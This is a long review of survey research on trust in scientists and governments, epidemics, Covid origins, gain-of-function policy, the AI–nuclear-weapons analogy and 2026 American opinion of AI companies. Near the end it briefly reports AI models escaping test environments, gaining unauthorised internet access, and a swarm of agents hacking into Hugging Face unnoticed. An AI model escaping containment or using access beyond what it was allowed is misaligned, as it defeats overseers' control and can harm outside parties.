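National averages cannot show whether the people who trusted scientists also followed the rules. For *Trust in Scientists in Times of Pandemic*, Algan, Cohen and colleagues collected about 54,000 survey responses in 12 countries, in four rounds between March and December 2020. On average, 84% of respondents trusted scientists and 49% trusted the government.

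The table shows how people with each kind of trust differed from people without it, after adjustment for age, income, health, politics and other characteristics. Compliance and support for restrictions are each scored from 0 to 1.

| Kind of trust | Support for restrictions | Self-reported compliance | Willingness to be vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scientists | +0.07 | +0.09 | +23 points |
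| In the government | +0.02 | +0.02 | +10 points |
| In other people | −0.02 | −0.01 | Higher |

Trust in scientists mattered most for vaccination. Only 28% of people who distrusted scientists were willing to be vaccinated, but their average score for complying with health rules was 0.73. Fear of infection, social pressure and the police could all keep people at home whatever they thought of scientists. People deciding whether to take a new vaccine had to rely much more on what experts told them.

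In the United States and Brazil, by contrast, people who trusted the government complied less with health rules. Presidents Trump and Bolsonaro had both spoken out against restrictions. Trust in an authority apparently makes people more likely to follow it, which helps public health only if the authority supports the health rules.

People who trusted others were slightly less supportive of restrictions. French data suggest this is because they were much more likely to expect others to keep their distance voluntarily. Trusting people were also more willing to be vaccinated, so selfishness is an unlikely explanation. Algan and colleagues connect the lower support for restrictions to earlier research in which people in low-trust countries wanted more regulation. Distrust of strangers can therefore increase support for rules, even though distrust of the scientists who recommend them reduces it.

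This seems to contradict the comparison of 177 countries, in which social trust had the strongest link with fewer infections, but both results could be right. People may say that most others can be trusted because most people around them are considerate. A country of considerate people could have fewer infections even if its most trusting residents take slightly less care than their neighbours.

### Does trust change behaviour?

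British research on GM food found that trust in regulators may result from people's attitudes rather than cause them. Algan and colleagues could examine this problem more closely because they questioned some of the same people in every round. When a person stopped trusting scientists, their compliance score fell by 0.04. Fixed characteristics, such as upbringing or temperament, cannot explain a change within one person. But the drop was less than half the 0.09 gap between people who trusted scientists and people who did not, so lasting differences between people probably account for much of that gap.

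The order of events is still uncertain. Someone tired of lockdown might have stopped complying first and then lost faith in the scientists who recommended it.

In a December 2020 experiment, researchers asked people whether they would wear a mask at home, and randomly varied who recommended it. When the prime minister or president recommended it, 19.8% agreed, compared with about 30% when the World Health Organization (WHO) or Nobel laureates in medicine did. France was an exception, as was Germany to a lesser extent. The experiment shows that the source of advice matters, although participants did not have to follow through and wear the mask.

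Self-reported compliance is also unreliable, since people may not want to admit breaking rules. Phone data are better evidence of behaviour. Algan and colleagues cite a study using such data, which found that people reduced their movements more during the first lockdown in European regions where trust in government had been higher before the pandemic.

In France, trust in scientists fell from 87% to 70% between March and December 2020. It also fell in Brazil, Italy and Poland, and in all four countries a growing share of people thought that scientists were hiding information. Trust in government had been very low in these countries at the start, so the researchers suggested that distrust of officials had spread to the scientists advising them, but four countries are too few to confirm this.

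### People who were young during an epidemic

In *The Political Scar of Epidemics*, Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy (2024) tested whether epidemics can damage trust for decades. They matched Gallup surveys of about 750,000 people in 142 countries, taken between 2006 and 2018, to records of 47 epidemics since 1970, including cholera, Ebola and swine flu.

They focused on people who were 18 to 25 during an epidemic, because psychologists think political attitudes form at about that age and then change little. For each respondent, they calculated the average share of the country's population that epidemics affected each year while the respondent was 18 to 25. The highest figure was 3.2%. They then compared people of different ages within the same country, allowing for the usual differences between generations.

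People with the highest exposure were 5.1 percentage points less likely than unexposed people to have confidence in the national government. They were also 6.2 points less likely to approve of the country's leader and 7.2 points less likely to believe elections were honest. The effects were up to four times larger among respondents aged 26 to 35 and lasted for about two decades. Exposure at younger or older ages had no similar effect.

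The companion study *Revenge of the Experts* (Eichengreen, Aksoy and Saka, 2020) used a 2018 survey of more than 75,000 people in 138 countries to examine trust in science. The table combines the results.

| Fell after an epidemic in youth | No clear change |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the national government | Confidence in the military |
| Approval of the country's leader | Confidence in banks |
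| Confidence in honest elections | Confidence in the media |
| Confidence in the health system | Having friends or relatives to count on |
| Trust in scientists and in the benefits of their work | Views of science as an endeavour |

People who had lived through epidemics when young therefore lost trust mainly in the people and institutions responsible for dealing with the disease, rather than in everything. Social trust seems to have survived, although the survey had no direct question about it, so the researchers used substitutes such as whether people had recently helped a stranger.

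The loss of trust also affected behaviour. People exposed when young were less likely to vote later in life but more likely to join a peaceful demonstration or sign a petition. The companion study found that they also had more negative views of vaccines and were less likely to have their children vaccinated.

Eichengreen and colleagues think people lost trust mainly because their governments responded poorly. The loss of trust was more than twice as large among people who had lived under weak governments, and the researchers found no similar loss after exposure to illnesses that do not spread from person to person. However, they had no records of how governments handled past epidemics, so they used each government's unity, legislative strength and popularity as a rough guide. Exposed people also earned less and were less likely to have a job later, which may have added to their dissatisfaction.

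When the researchers compared only people interviewed in the same country and year, the losses shrank to about 1.6 points for the government, 1.9 for the leader and 3.8 for elections. Only the most severe epidemics had a clear effect. An epidemic can also increase trust. During the West African Ebola outbreak of 2013 to 2016, trust in government rose more in harder-hit regions, especially where the authorities had responded well.

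It is too early to know whether Covid-19 will have the same kind of effect. Trust in scientists initially rose in several countries, and in the United States it peaked in April 2020 before falling. A British survey of 2,035 adults, reported in *Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased*, found that 33% trusted scientists more than before the pandemic and 7% trusted them less. But figures for all adults could hide a lasting loss of trust among young people. Those who were 18 to 25 in 2020 are now in their mid-twenties to early thirties, the age at which the effect of earlier epidemics was strongest, so researchers could soon test for such a loss.

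### Where did the virus come from?

Many people also suspect scientists of causing the pandemic. The first known outbreak was in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a market that sold live wild animals and a leading coronavirus research laboratory. The virus may have passed to people from an animal or escaped from a laboratory by accident.

Supporters of an animal origin point out that many early cases clustered around the market, where investigators later found genetic material from the virus alongside that of animals that could have carried it. Supporters of a laboratory origin stress that Wuhan researchers collected and experimented on related viruses from bats that live far from the city. But nobody has found an infected animal from before the outbreak or shown that a laboratory had this virus before then.

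A laboratory accident would not necessarily mean that scientists had made the virus, because a researcher could have caught a natural virus while collecting or handling samples.

In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in the *Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. One of them, Peter Daszak, ran an organisation that had passed American research money to the Wuhan laboratory, and the statement did not disclose this. In May 2021, another group of scientists published a letter in *Science* calling for an investigation that took both a natural origin and a laboratory origin seriously. The undisclosed connection gave people a reason to doubt the first group's motives, but it is not evidence about where the virus came from.

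In June 2025, WHO published an assessment of the virus's origin by 27 independent experts, who had not received much of the information they needed (WHO, 2025). According to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*, the group concluded that most of the available evidence supports an animal origin but could not rule out a laboratory accident. Its chair told Health Policy Watch that the idea of deliberate manipulation was "largely unsupported" and that the origin would remain inconclusive without more data.

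Governments also disagree about where the virus came from, and American intelligence agencies disagree with one another (Science-Based Medicine). In April 2025, the White House launched a website declaring that the virus came from a Chinese laboratory, while Chinese officials have suggested that it could have come from the United States (Rascius, 2025, *Do you trust what government says on COVID origins?*).

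China's failure to share the data is a good reason to distrust its officials, but it does not strongly favour either explanation, because the officials could have wanted to hide a laboratory accident or a badly regulated trade in wild animals.

Americans are much more likely than most scientists to believe that the virus came from a laboratory. In YouGov polls, the share who thought it definitely or probably came from a Chinese laboratory rose from 54% in May 2020 to 59% in mid-2021 and 66% in early 2023. In the 2023 poll, 85% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats thought so.

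Other polls gave lower figures. Pew Research Center's *Nearly three-in-ten Americans believe COVID-19 was made in a lab* found that in March 2020, 43% of Americans thought the virus had come about naturally and 29% thought someone had created it in a laboratory. In a 2021 poll reported in The Week's *Poll*, 52% believed the virus came from a laboratory and 28% believed it came from an infected animal. Pew's result is not directly comparable with the others because its question was about creating a virus, which is a stronger claim than an accidental escape.

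### The American ban on "dangerous" gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research changes an organism so that it acquires a new ability or improves an existing one. Much of it is harmless. The dispute is about experiments that could make a virus or other pathogen spread more easily, cause worse illness or resist treatment.

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered bird flu viruses so that they could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Supporters say this work helps scientists recognise dangerous changes in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics say an accident could start the kind of pandemic the research is meant to prevent. The American government stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014, then allowed them again in 2017, subject to case-by-case review.

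In May 2025, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for a new policy. The order covered activities similar to those in earlier rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) began suspending projects, but the White House missed its deadline for the full policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised the NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that the delay was very disappointing and had no practical justification.

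The government finally released the policy on 28 July 2026. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains its main provisions. The government will not fund research on any biological agent if the work could seriously harm society and is intended to produce certain dangerous results, or has a substantial risk of producing them. Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of particular organisms. The government may still fund borderline projects after a review of their risks and benefits, which must include an independent body outside the government. Institutions that break the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years.

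The policy restricts federal funding but does not make the research illegal. However, institutions that receive federal money must also monitor some work funded from other sources. The schedule in NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies 90 days to set up the independent review body and 120 days to publish detailed guidance. Projects the NIH had already flagged were to stay paused until both were in place.

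The independent body matters because the NIH both pays for biomedical research and oversees its safety, a conflict of interest like the Atomic Energy Commission's. A reviewer with no stake in the research should be easier to trust, though legal independence did little to increase trust in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in Nevada.

Scientists disagree about the policy. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that the policy could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the virologist Wain-Hobson welcomes the ban and approves of reviewing borderline cases individually, because no list could cover every possible experiment.

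The NIH also plans to replace the recombinant DNA guidelines that grew out of the Asilomar meeting. In August, NIH (2026) opened for public comment a draft that would cover all biological hazards but reduce paperwork for low-risk research. Officials had already held six regional meetings to hear from researchers, safety specialists and members of the public.

### Health rules and laboratory limits

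People who distrusted scientists were less willing to support or follow health rules. They could also want stricter limits on laboratories without contradicting themselves, because those limits restrict scientists rather than the public. Someone who thinks virologists are careless or dishonest has reason both to ignore their advice on masks and to want someone else to supervise their experiments.

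There is little direct evidence that people reason this way. *Two-Thirds of Americans Believe COVID-19 Originated in a Chinese Laboratory*, by the political group America's New Majority Project, argues that belief in a laboratory origin makes Americans more likely to support a ban on gain-of-function research. But it bases this argument on a poll about the virus's origin, not about the ban.

Party differences fit the idea only loosely. Republicans lost the most confidence in scientists and were the most likely to believe in a laboratory origin, and a Republican administration introduced the ban. However, 53% of Democrats also thought a laboratory origin was at least probable in 2023, when the great majority still had confidence in scientists, so many must have held both views. They could support stricter laboratory rules because they fear an accident, without thinking that scientists in general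 are dishonest. Wain-Hobson and Nickels are scientists, and their support for limits is not evidence of hostility to science.

People also opposed health rules for reasons other than distrust. Lockdowns closed businesses and kept families apart, while limits on virus research did not noticeably affect most people. Someone who trusted scientists completely could still oppose a lockdown and support a ban on laboratory virus research.

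Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking the same people, in one survey, how much they trust scientists, how dangerous they think virus research is, and whether they support health rules and laboratory limits. They should also ask who ought to enforce the limits, because people who distrust both scientists and the government may want laboratories strictly controlled but trust no existing agency to do it.

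## The comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, and public anxiety

The heads of several AI companies have publicly compared their own technology with nuclear weapons, whereas many virologists have defended their experiments against the charge that this work could start a pandemic.

### How the comparison spread

The comparison is older than ChatGPT. In 2019 Bill Gates called nuclear technology and AI rare examples of technologies that are both promising and dangerous, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. The comparison became common in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. That May, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

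Proposals for AI agencies based on nuclear ones came at about the same time. The leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wanted an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, made a similar proposal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also suggested an American agency modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

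Christopher Nolan, whose film *Oppenheimer* was released in July 2023, said that AI scientists had told him they were having an "Oppenheimer moment", and he called the film a cautionary tale. Gardels, in *An 'Oppenheimer Moment' For The Progenitors Of AI*, saw another parallel in Oppenheimer's later life. Officials revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after he opposed the hydrogen bomb and argued for working with adversaries to control nuclear weapons. Altman had just called for cooperation with China, and Gardels feared that anti-Chinese feeling in Washington would silence him too. A technology website was still quoting Nolan's phrase three years later, in Afifi-Sabet's (2026) *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan*.

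American officials, meanwhile, began to treat the Manhattan Project as a model. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) describes how, in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme to acquire advanced AI before anyone else. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, draws the opposite lesson, that scientists have the power to refuse and a duty to consider refusing.

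### What researchers take from nuclear history

Academics have used the comparison more carefully. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them by the problem they address.

| Problem | Nuclear history that researchers use | Example of a lesson or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Handling a new technology in its early years | The period from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed plans for international control | Start work on safety early, because secrecy will not keep rivals far behind |
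| Managing rivalry between countries | Arms races and deterrence | Deter any country from using AI to dominate the others |
| Designing international bodies and agreements | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Keep track of advanced computer chips, much as inspectors keep track of uranium |
| Regulating safety within a country | Safety rules and liability law for nuclear power | Make developers demonstrate that a risk is below a fixed limit |

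Critics often say that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare. Hatz replies that researchers use the comparison in three ways that do not depend on close similarity.

One use of the comparison is to borrow concepts. During the Cold War, "mutual assured destruction" meant that neither superpower could attack without expecting the other to destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this idea as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If a country tried to gain dominance with a superintelligent AI, its rivals could attack the data centres and other infrastructure it needed, so it would have less reason to try. For this to work, rivals have to notice the attempt in time, but AI does not have to resemble a bomb. An important difference is that the nuclear threat deterred countries from using weapons they already had, whereas the AI threat is meant to stop them from building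 a superintelligent AI.

Researchers also draw warnings from the history of nuclear weapons. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project. Secrets leaked from Los Alamos, so they would probably leak from an AI laboratory too, and rival teams would be close behind. A developer that had left its safety research until the last moment would then have very little time to do it. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Countries that are behind in AI could see a similar plan the same way.

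The comparison's remaining use is to widen the range of policies people will consider. Governments seriously discussed the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans, which would normally have sounded naive. Researchers who have revived the idea of international control for AI can point to that precedent.

Hatz makes a good case that nuclear history offers useful concepts and warnings, since a policy can be worth studying precisely because it would fail for AI. The benefit of widening the range of policies people consider is less clear, because nuclear history makes it easier to propose a crash programme to win a race as well as international control. The review's method also favours finding the comparison useful, because Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. This would mostly have left out writers who considered the comparison and found it useless.

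### Where the comparison breaks down

The most common objection to the comparison is that AI is a general-purpose technology. The line between peaceful and military nuclear work is fairly clear, because a country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade. Klyman and Piliero argue that AI has no such line. A system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) therefore uses nuclear technology as a guide only to AI's most extreme risks, and the Industrial Revolution as a guide to its effects on work.

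Private companies also build most AI, whereas governments built nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies produced 51 notable AI models and governments produced two. Governments that signed an AI treaty would be making commitments about work done mostly by private companies.

AI is also much harder to detect and contain. Reactors, fuel and centrifuges are fairly easy to notice when they cross a border, but once a developer releases a model openly, anyone can copy it and cheaply remove its safeguards by training it on additional data. Chips are the main exception, because they are physical objects and few countries can make the most advanced ones. But chips do not give off radiation, so they would be harder for inspectors to detect than uranium, and controlling them does nothing about models that already exist.

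A 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval Politika reproduces in Russian as *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, adds that the nuclear system was less successful than its admirers think. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland largely because of the cost. Countries determined to have the bomb, such as India, Pakistan and North Korea, got it anyway. The world also came very close to nuclear war in 1962. If luck and American power explain much of the good record, an IAEA for AI would achieve less than people hope.

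These are strong objections to copying nuclear institutions. They are weaker against Hatz's position, which accepts most of the differences, and they do not affect one comparison that Gibbons finds useful. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement, and most Americans are uncomfortable with that. The head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. The decisions have little in common technically, but both raise the question of whether one person should have so much power.

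### Does nuclear history make people anxious about AI?

Politicians and executives could constantly compare AI with nuclear weapons without much effect on everyone else. To show that the comparison makes people anxious, researchers would need evidence that fear of nuclear weapons has made people more afraid of AI, not merely that people fear both.

People might fear both AI and nuclear weapons without one fear causing the other. Paul Slovic's earlier research on perceived risk found that people dread hazards that seem catastrophic, involuntary and hard to control, and that they worry more about dangers that are new and invisible. AI could seem to have all these qualities even to someone who had never heard of Hiroshima. The old tales of mad scientists and monsters that Spencer Weart found behind nuclear fear could also feed fear of AI directly.

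Commentators provide the weakest evidence. Gibbons calls the comparison "ubiquitous" in government, policy debates and the media, which is a claim about what people say in public. Galloway (2026), in *Oppenheimer, Inc*, criticises private control of AI by asking whether the country would have let Oppenheimer raise venture capital and sell bombs to companies. But Galloway chose the comparison to explain existing alarm, so it provides little evidence of what caused that alarm.

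Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid three people to label each one for optimism, pessimism and particular hopes and fears. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the period, but the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s.

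The timing does not fit the simple explanation that fear of nuclear weapons spread to AI. In the late 1980s, "space weapons" was among the subjects most closely associated with AI in the newspaper, and one article discussed using AI to run President Reagan's planned defence against nuclear missiles. Yet fear of losing control of AI was much rarer then than after 2009, when the Cold War had been over for almost two decades. Coverage of AI grew sharply from late 2009, after advances in machine learning and a front-page story about that year's meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar. Fast and Horvitz do not claim to know the cause.

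Fast and Horvitz's figures on loss of control are also rough. They found only 231 mentions in 30 years, about eight a year, and counted a mention even if only one worker had labeled it as such. When they checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. Newspapers are an imperfect guide to what their readers think, and these archives end years before the 2023 statement.

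Surveys can measure the public's views directly, but most do not separate views of AI from views of the things it is compared with. Majorities of Americans agreed with the 2023 statement when pollsters read it to them, but because the statement mentions nuclear war, their agreement does not show whether that mention persuaded anyone. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 which of several dangers was most likely to cause human extinction, about four in ten chose nuclear war and fewer than one in ten chose AI. Most people therefore did not regard the two as equal threats, although AI has advanced enormously since then.

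Another survey, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), asked how likely an AI arms race was to lead to fighting between the United States and China. People could have rated this likely because they feared AI, China or both. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, found that views of military AI mostly follow views of AI in general. If people thought of AI mainly as a weapon, one would expect their views of military AI to shape their views of AI in general instead. However, either view could have come first.

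The idea of a race with China does not seem to dominate American opinion either. In June 2026, 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a poll of 2,702 voters, most of whom preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents that politicians have used the race mostly as an argument against such rules, so Cold War language can serve people who want less governance as well as people who want more.

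### Experiments on arms races and extinction

Experiments provide the strongest evidence because researchers decide who sees which message. The experiment closest to the nuclear comparison is part of Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, which the Oxford research group GovAI published in 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains the design. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people read nothing more, while others read one of three short news articles:

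- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a senior security official.
- The war-risk article warned that the race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The "common humanity" article gave the same warning about war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether they agreed that the country should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that required some sacrifice. On average they agreed weakly with both. The war-risk article reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%, but the articles otherwise had little effect.

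This only weakly supports the idea that fear of war changes opinion. The Hawking article also warned of a catastrophic war and had no clear effect, so the warning alone cannot explain the result. Musk's name, the wording or chance may have mattered too. The experiment also cannot show the effect of the phrase "arms race", because everyone read it. The questions were about policy, so the answers do not show whether anyone became more anxious.

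Later experiments measured worry about AI but did not test the effect of comparing it with nuclear weapons. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic threat, others described harm it was already doing, and others emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms such as bias. Participants were still much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

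Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern more than those about extinction. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives. They wanted messages that would mobilise the public, so they were interested in political engagement as much as fear. The two do not always go together, as in 1946, when Americans knew that the bomb could destroy cities but half said they were not worried at all.

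*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tests whether describing AI in human terms affects people's views, including their concern about losing control of it. This study, too, does not vary whether AI is compared with nuclear weapons.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of nuclear memory. An experiment could do so by describing the same AI danger to three groups, comparing it with nuclear war for the first, with an equally deadly pandemic for the second, and with nothing for the third. If the nuclear comparison caused more anxiety than the pandemic comparison, something about nuclear war other than its scale would be causing the difference. If that something is memory, the effect should also be larger among people old enough to remember the Cold War. Until someone runs such a study, the claim that nuclear history feeds anxiety about AI is plausible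 but unproven.

### Other sources of anxiety

Of the other possible explanations for public anxiety about AI, fiction is the hardest to separate from the memory of nuclear weapons. Stories of machines that turn on their makers are older than the bomb. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, artificial workers rebel and wipe out humanity. In the 1980s, films such as *WarGames* and *The Terminator* combined this fear with the fear of nuclear war by putting computers in charge of nuclear missiles. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that this tradition helps to explain the attention given to a King's College London study in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Someone who is afraid after reading about that study could be thinking of Hiroshima, *The Terminator* or just the study itself.

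Most experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought the dominant stories about AI came from Hollywood and science fiction. But they were describing the public from the outside, and people who work on AI may be especially irritated by films about it.

Comparisons between countries suggest that memories of nuclear weapons are not the main cause of public anxiety about AI. Japan is the only country that has suffered a nuclear attack, yet international surveys have repeatedly found the Japanese much less nervous about AI than Americans. Fiction might explain this better. Japan's most famous post-war robot, Astro Boy, is a friendly hero who runs on nuclear power and whose Japanese name means "Mighty Atom". China also lived through the nuclear arms race, but Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, found that 80% of 1,028 students at two elite Chinese universities expected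 AI to do more good than harm. Those students have unusually good prospects, so they are a poor guide to the rest of the country. These countries also differ in many other ways, including their economies and how much people trust their governments.

There is better evidence that worry about jobs drives public anxiety about AI than that fiction or the comparison with nuclear weapons does. Trippenbach and colleagues found this worry in their message tests, and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) summarises research indicating that most people worry more about losing work than about extinction. The nuclear comparison is not needed to explain this, because someone like a translator who is losing clients to a chatbot already has a reason to be anxious.

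Experience of social media may also contribute to public anxiety about AI. Many people watched technology companies promise to connect the world, then saw disinformation and bitter arguments spread on their platforms. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, lists such problems among the disruption that AI is already causing, and argues that AI's dangers resemble the slow and uncertain spread of damage in a nuclear winter more than the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. Confidence in large technology companies is very low. But people could distrust these companies because of social media without being frightened of AI, and there is little direct evidence that this distrust has led to fear of AI.

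In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that advanced models had got out of their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a summary of the *Foreign Affairs* article, reports its argument that such events are too remote from everyday life to create lasting political pressure. The incidents worried officials in Washington but have not caused large-scale harm, so AI has had no event like Hiroshima to make an abstract danger concrete.

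Galloway describes a more dramatic effect from a single resignation, when a 27-year-old left an AI company in September 2026 after only four months and set off a "global panic". The public could not inspect the models, but it could see that someone who worked with them was frightened. Most people also encounter the nuclear comparison through warnings from those who build AI, so its effect may depend on what they think of the speaker. Someone who trusts an executive's expertise has good reason to be alarmed when that executive compares AI with the bomb, while someone who doubts the executive's motives may hear only a boast about the product's power.

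## American opinion of AI companies and government in 2026

By autumn 2026, most Americans distrusted the executives who were warning them about AI. In late September, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most also doubted that the federal government could regulate those companies well.

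### Who controls advanced AI

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build most of the country's advanced AI models. They decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it. The federal government has no agency that licenses AI models the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors.

The government is also a customer of AI companies, which gives it another kind of influence over them. The Washington Times (2026) reports that early in the year President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the government use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

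In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In September, a researcher publicly left Anthropic over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still working there, put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to slow development of the most advanced models.

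On 29 September, Trump announced that the industry would police itself. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), executives agreed to voluntary measures in place of new federal rules. They would tighten their internal controls and let outside evaluators assess their models. elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* adds that about twenty executives took part and agreed to meet regularly to work out best practice.

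Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, just before the agreement was announced, so the poll did not measure opinion of the agreement itself. It found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. The agreement included independent assessment but did not make it compulsory. The poll cannot show whether people who want compulsory standards would accept a voluntary deal as a first step or reject it as a substitute.

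### Trust in the companies

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Fifty-nine percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024.

In November, Pew asked a broader question, about whether the leaders of technology companies would act in the public's best interests. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports that 33% had confidence in them. *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026), a local news report, divides this into 4% who had a great deal of confidence and 29% who had a fair amount. Pew asked 1,754 people the question, roughly half of the full sample.

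The public had about as much confidence in the leaders of technology companies as in elected officials (32%), and slightly less than in business leaders in general (38%). Confidence was higher in journalists (52%) and the military (75%). Many people who build AI are scientists, but their employers seem to gain little from the public's far greater confidence in scientists.

Distrust of the companies seems to be partly about their motives. CBS News (2026) reports a May survey of 2,064 adults that asked why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted to gain more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine and to simplify everyday tasks. Many people must therefore have seen both selfish and helpful motives.

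People also distinguish between companies, though few trust any of them much. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a consultancy's poll of 1,566 registered voters in May, asked which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Google came first with 10%, while 59% chose none or were unsure. Overall, voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably, and Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI unfavourably. People may therefore like a company for its older products without trusting it to develop AI.

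How executives rank depends on whom pollsters ask. In the Veleonis poll, unfavourable views of OpenAI's Sam Altman exceeded favourable ones by 51 points, compared with 33 points for Amodei and 3 for Microsoft's Satya Nadella. In a CNBC poll of adults aged 18 to 34, reported by TechSpot, only 31% trusted Altman to act responsibly on AI, but that placed him second among nine technology leaders.

People use AI chatbots despite distrust of the companies that make them. In Pew's February survey, 49% of adults said they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although a change in the question may account for some of the increase. Someone can find a chatbot useful for work and still think its maker puts profit before safety. Using a chatbot also requires much less trust than living beside a nuclear waste repository, because people can check at least some of the chatbot's answers and can stop using it.

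### Trust in government, and the reversal by party

In the same February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Since 59% doubted the companies, at least 26% must have doubted both, and the overlap is probably much larger. Relative trust offers these people little guidance because they trust neither side.

Other polls that worded the question differently found similar doubts. Fox News (2026) found in January that 63% of 1,005 registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In the May CBS survey, two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that people use AI appropriately. According to Stanford HAI (2026), 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with an average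 of 54%.

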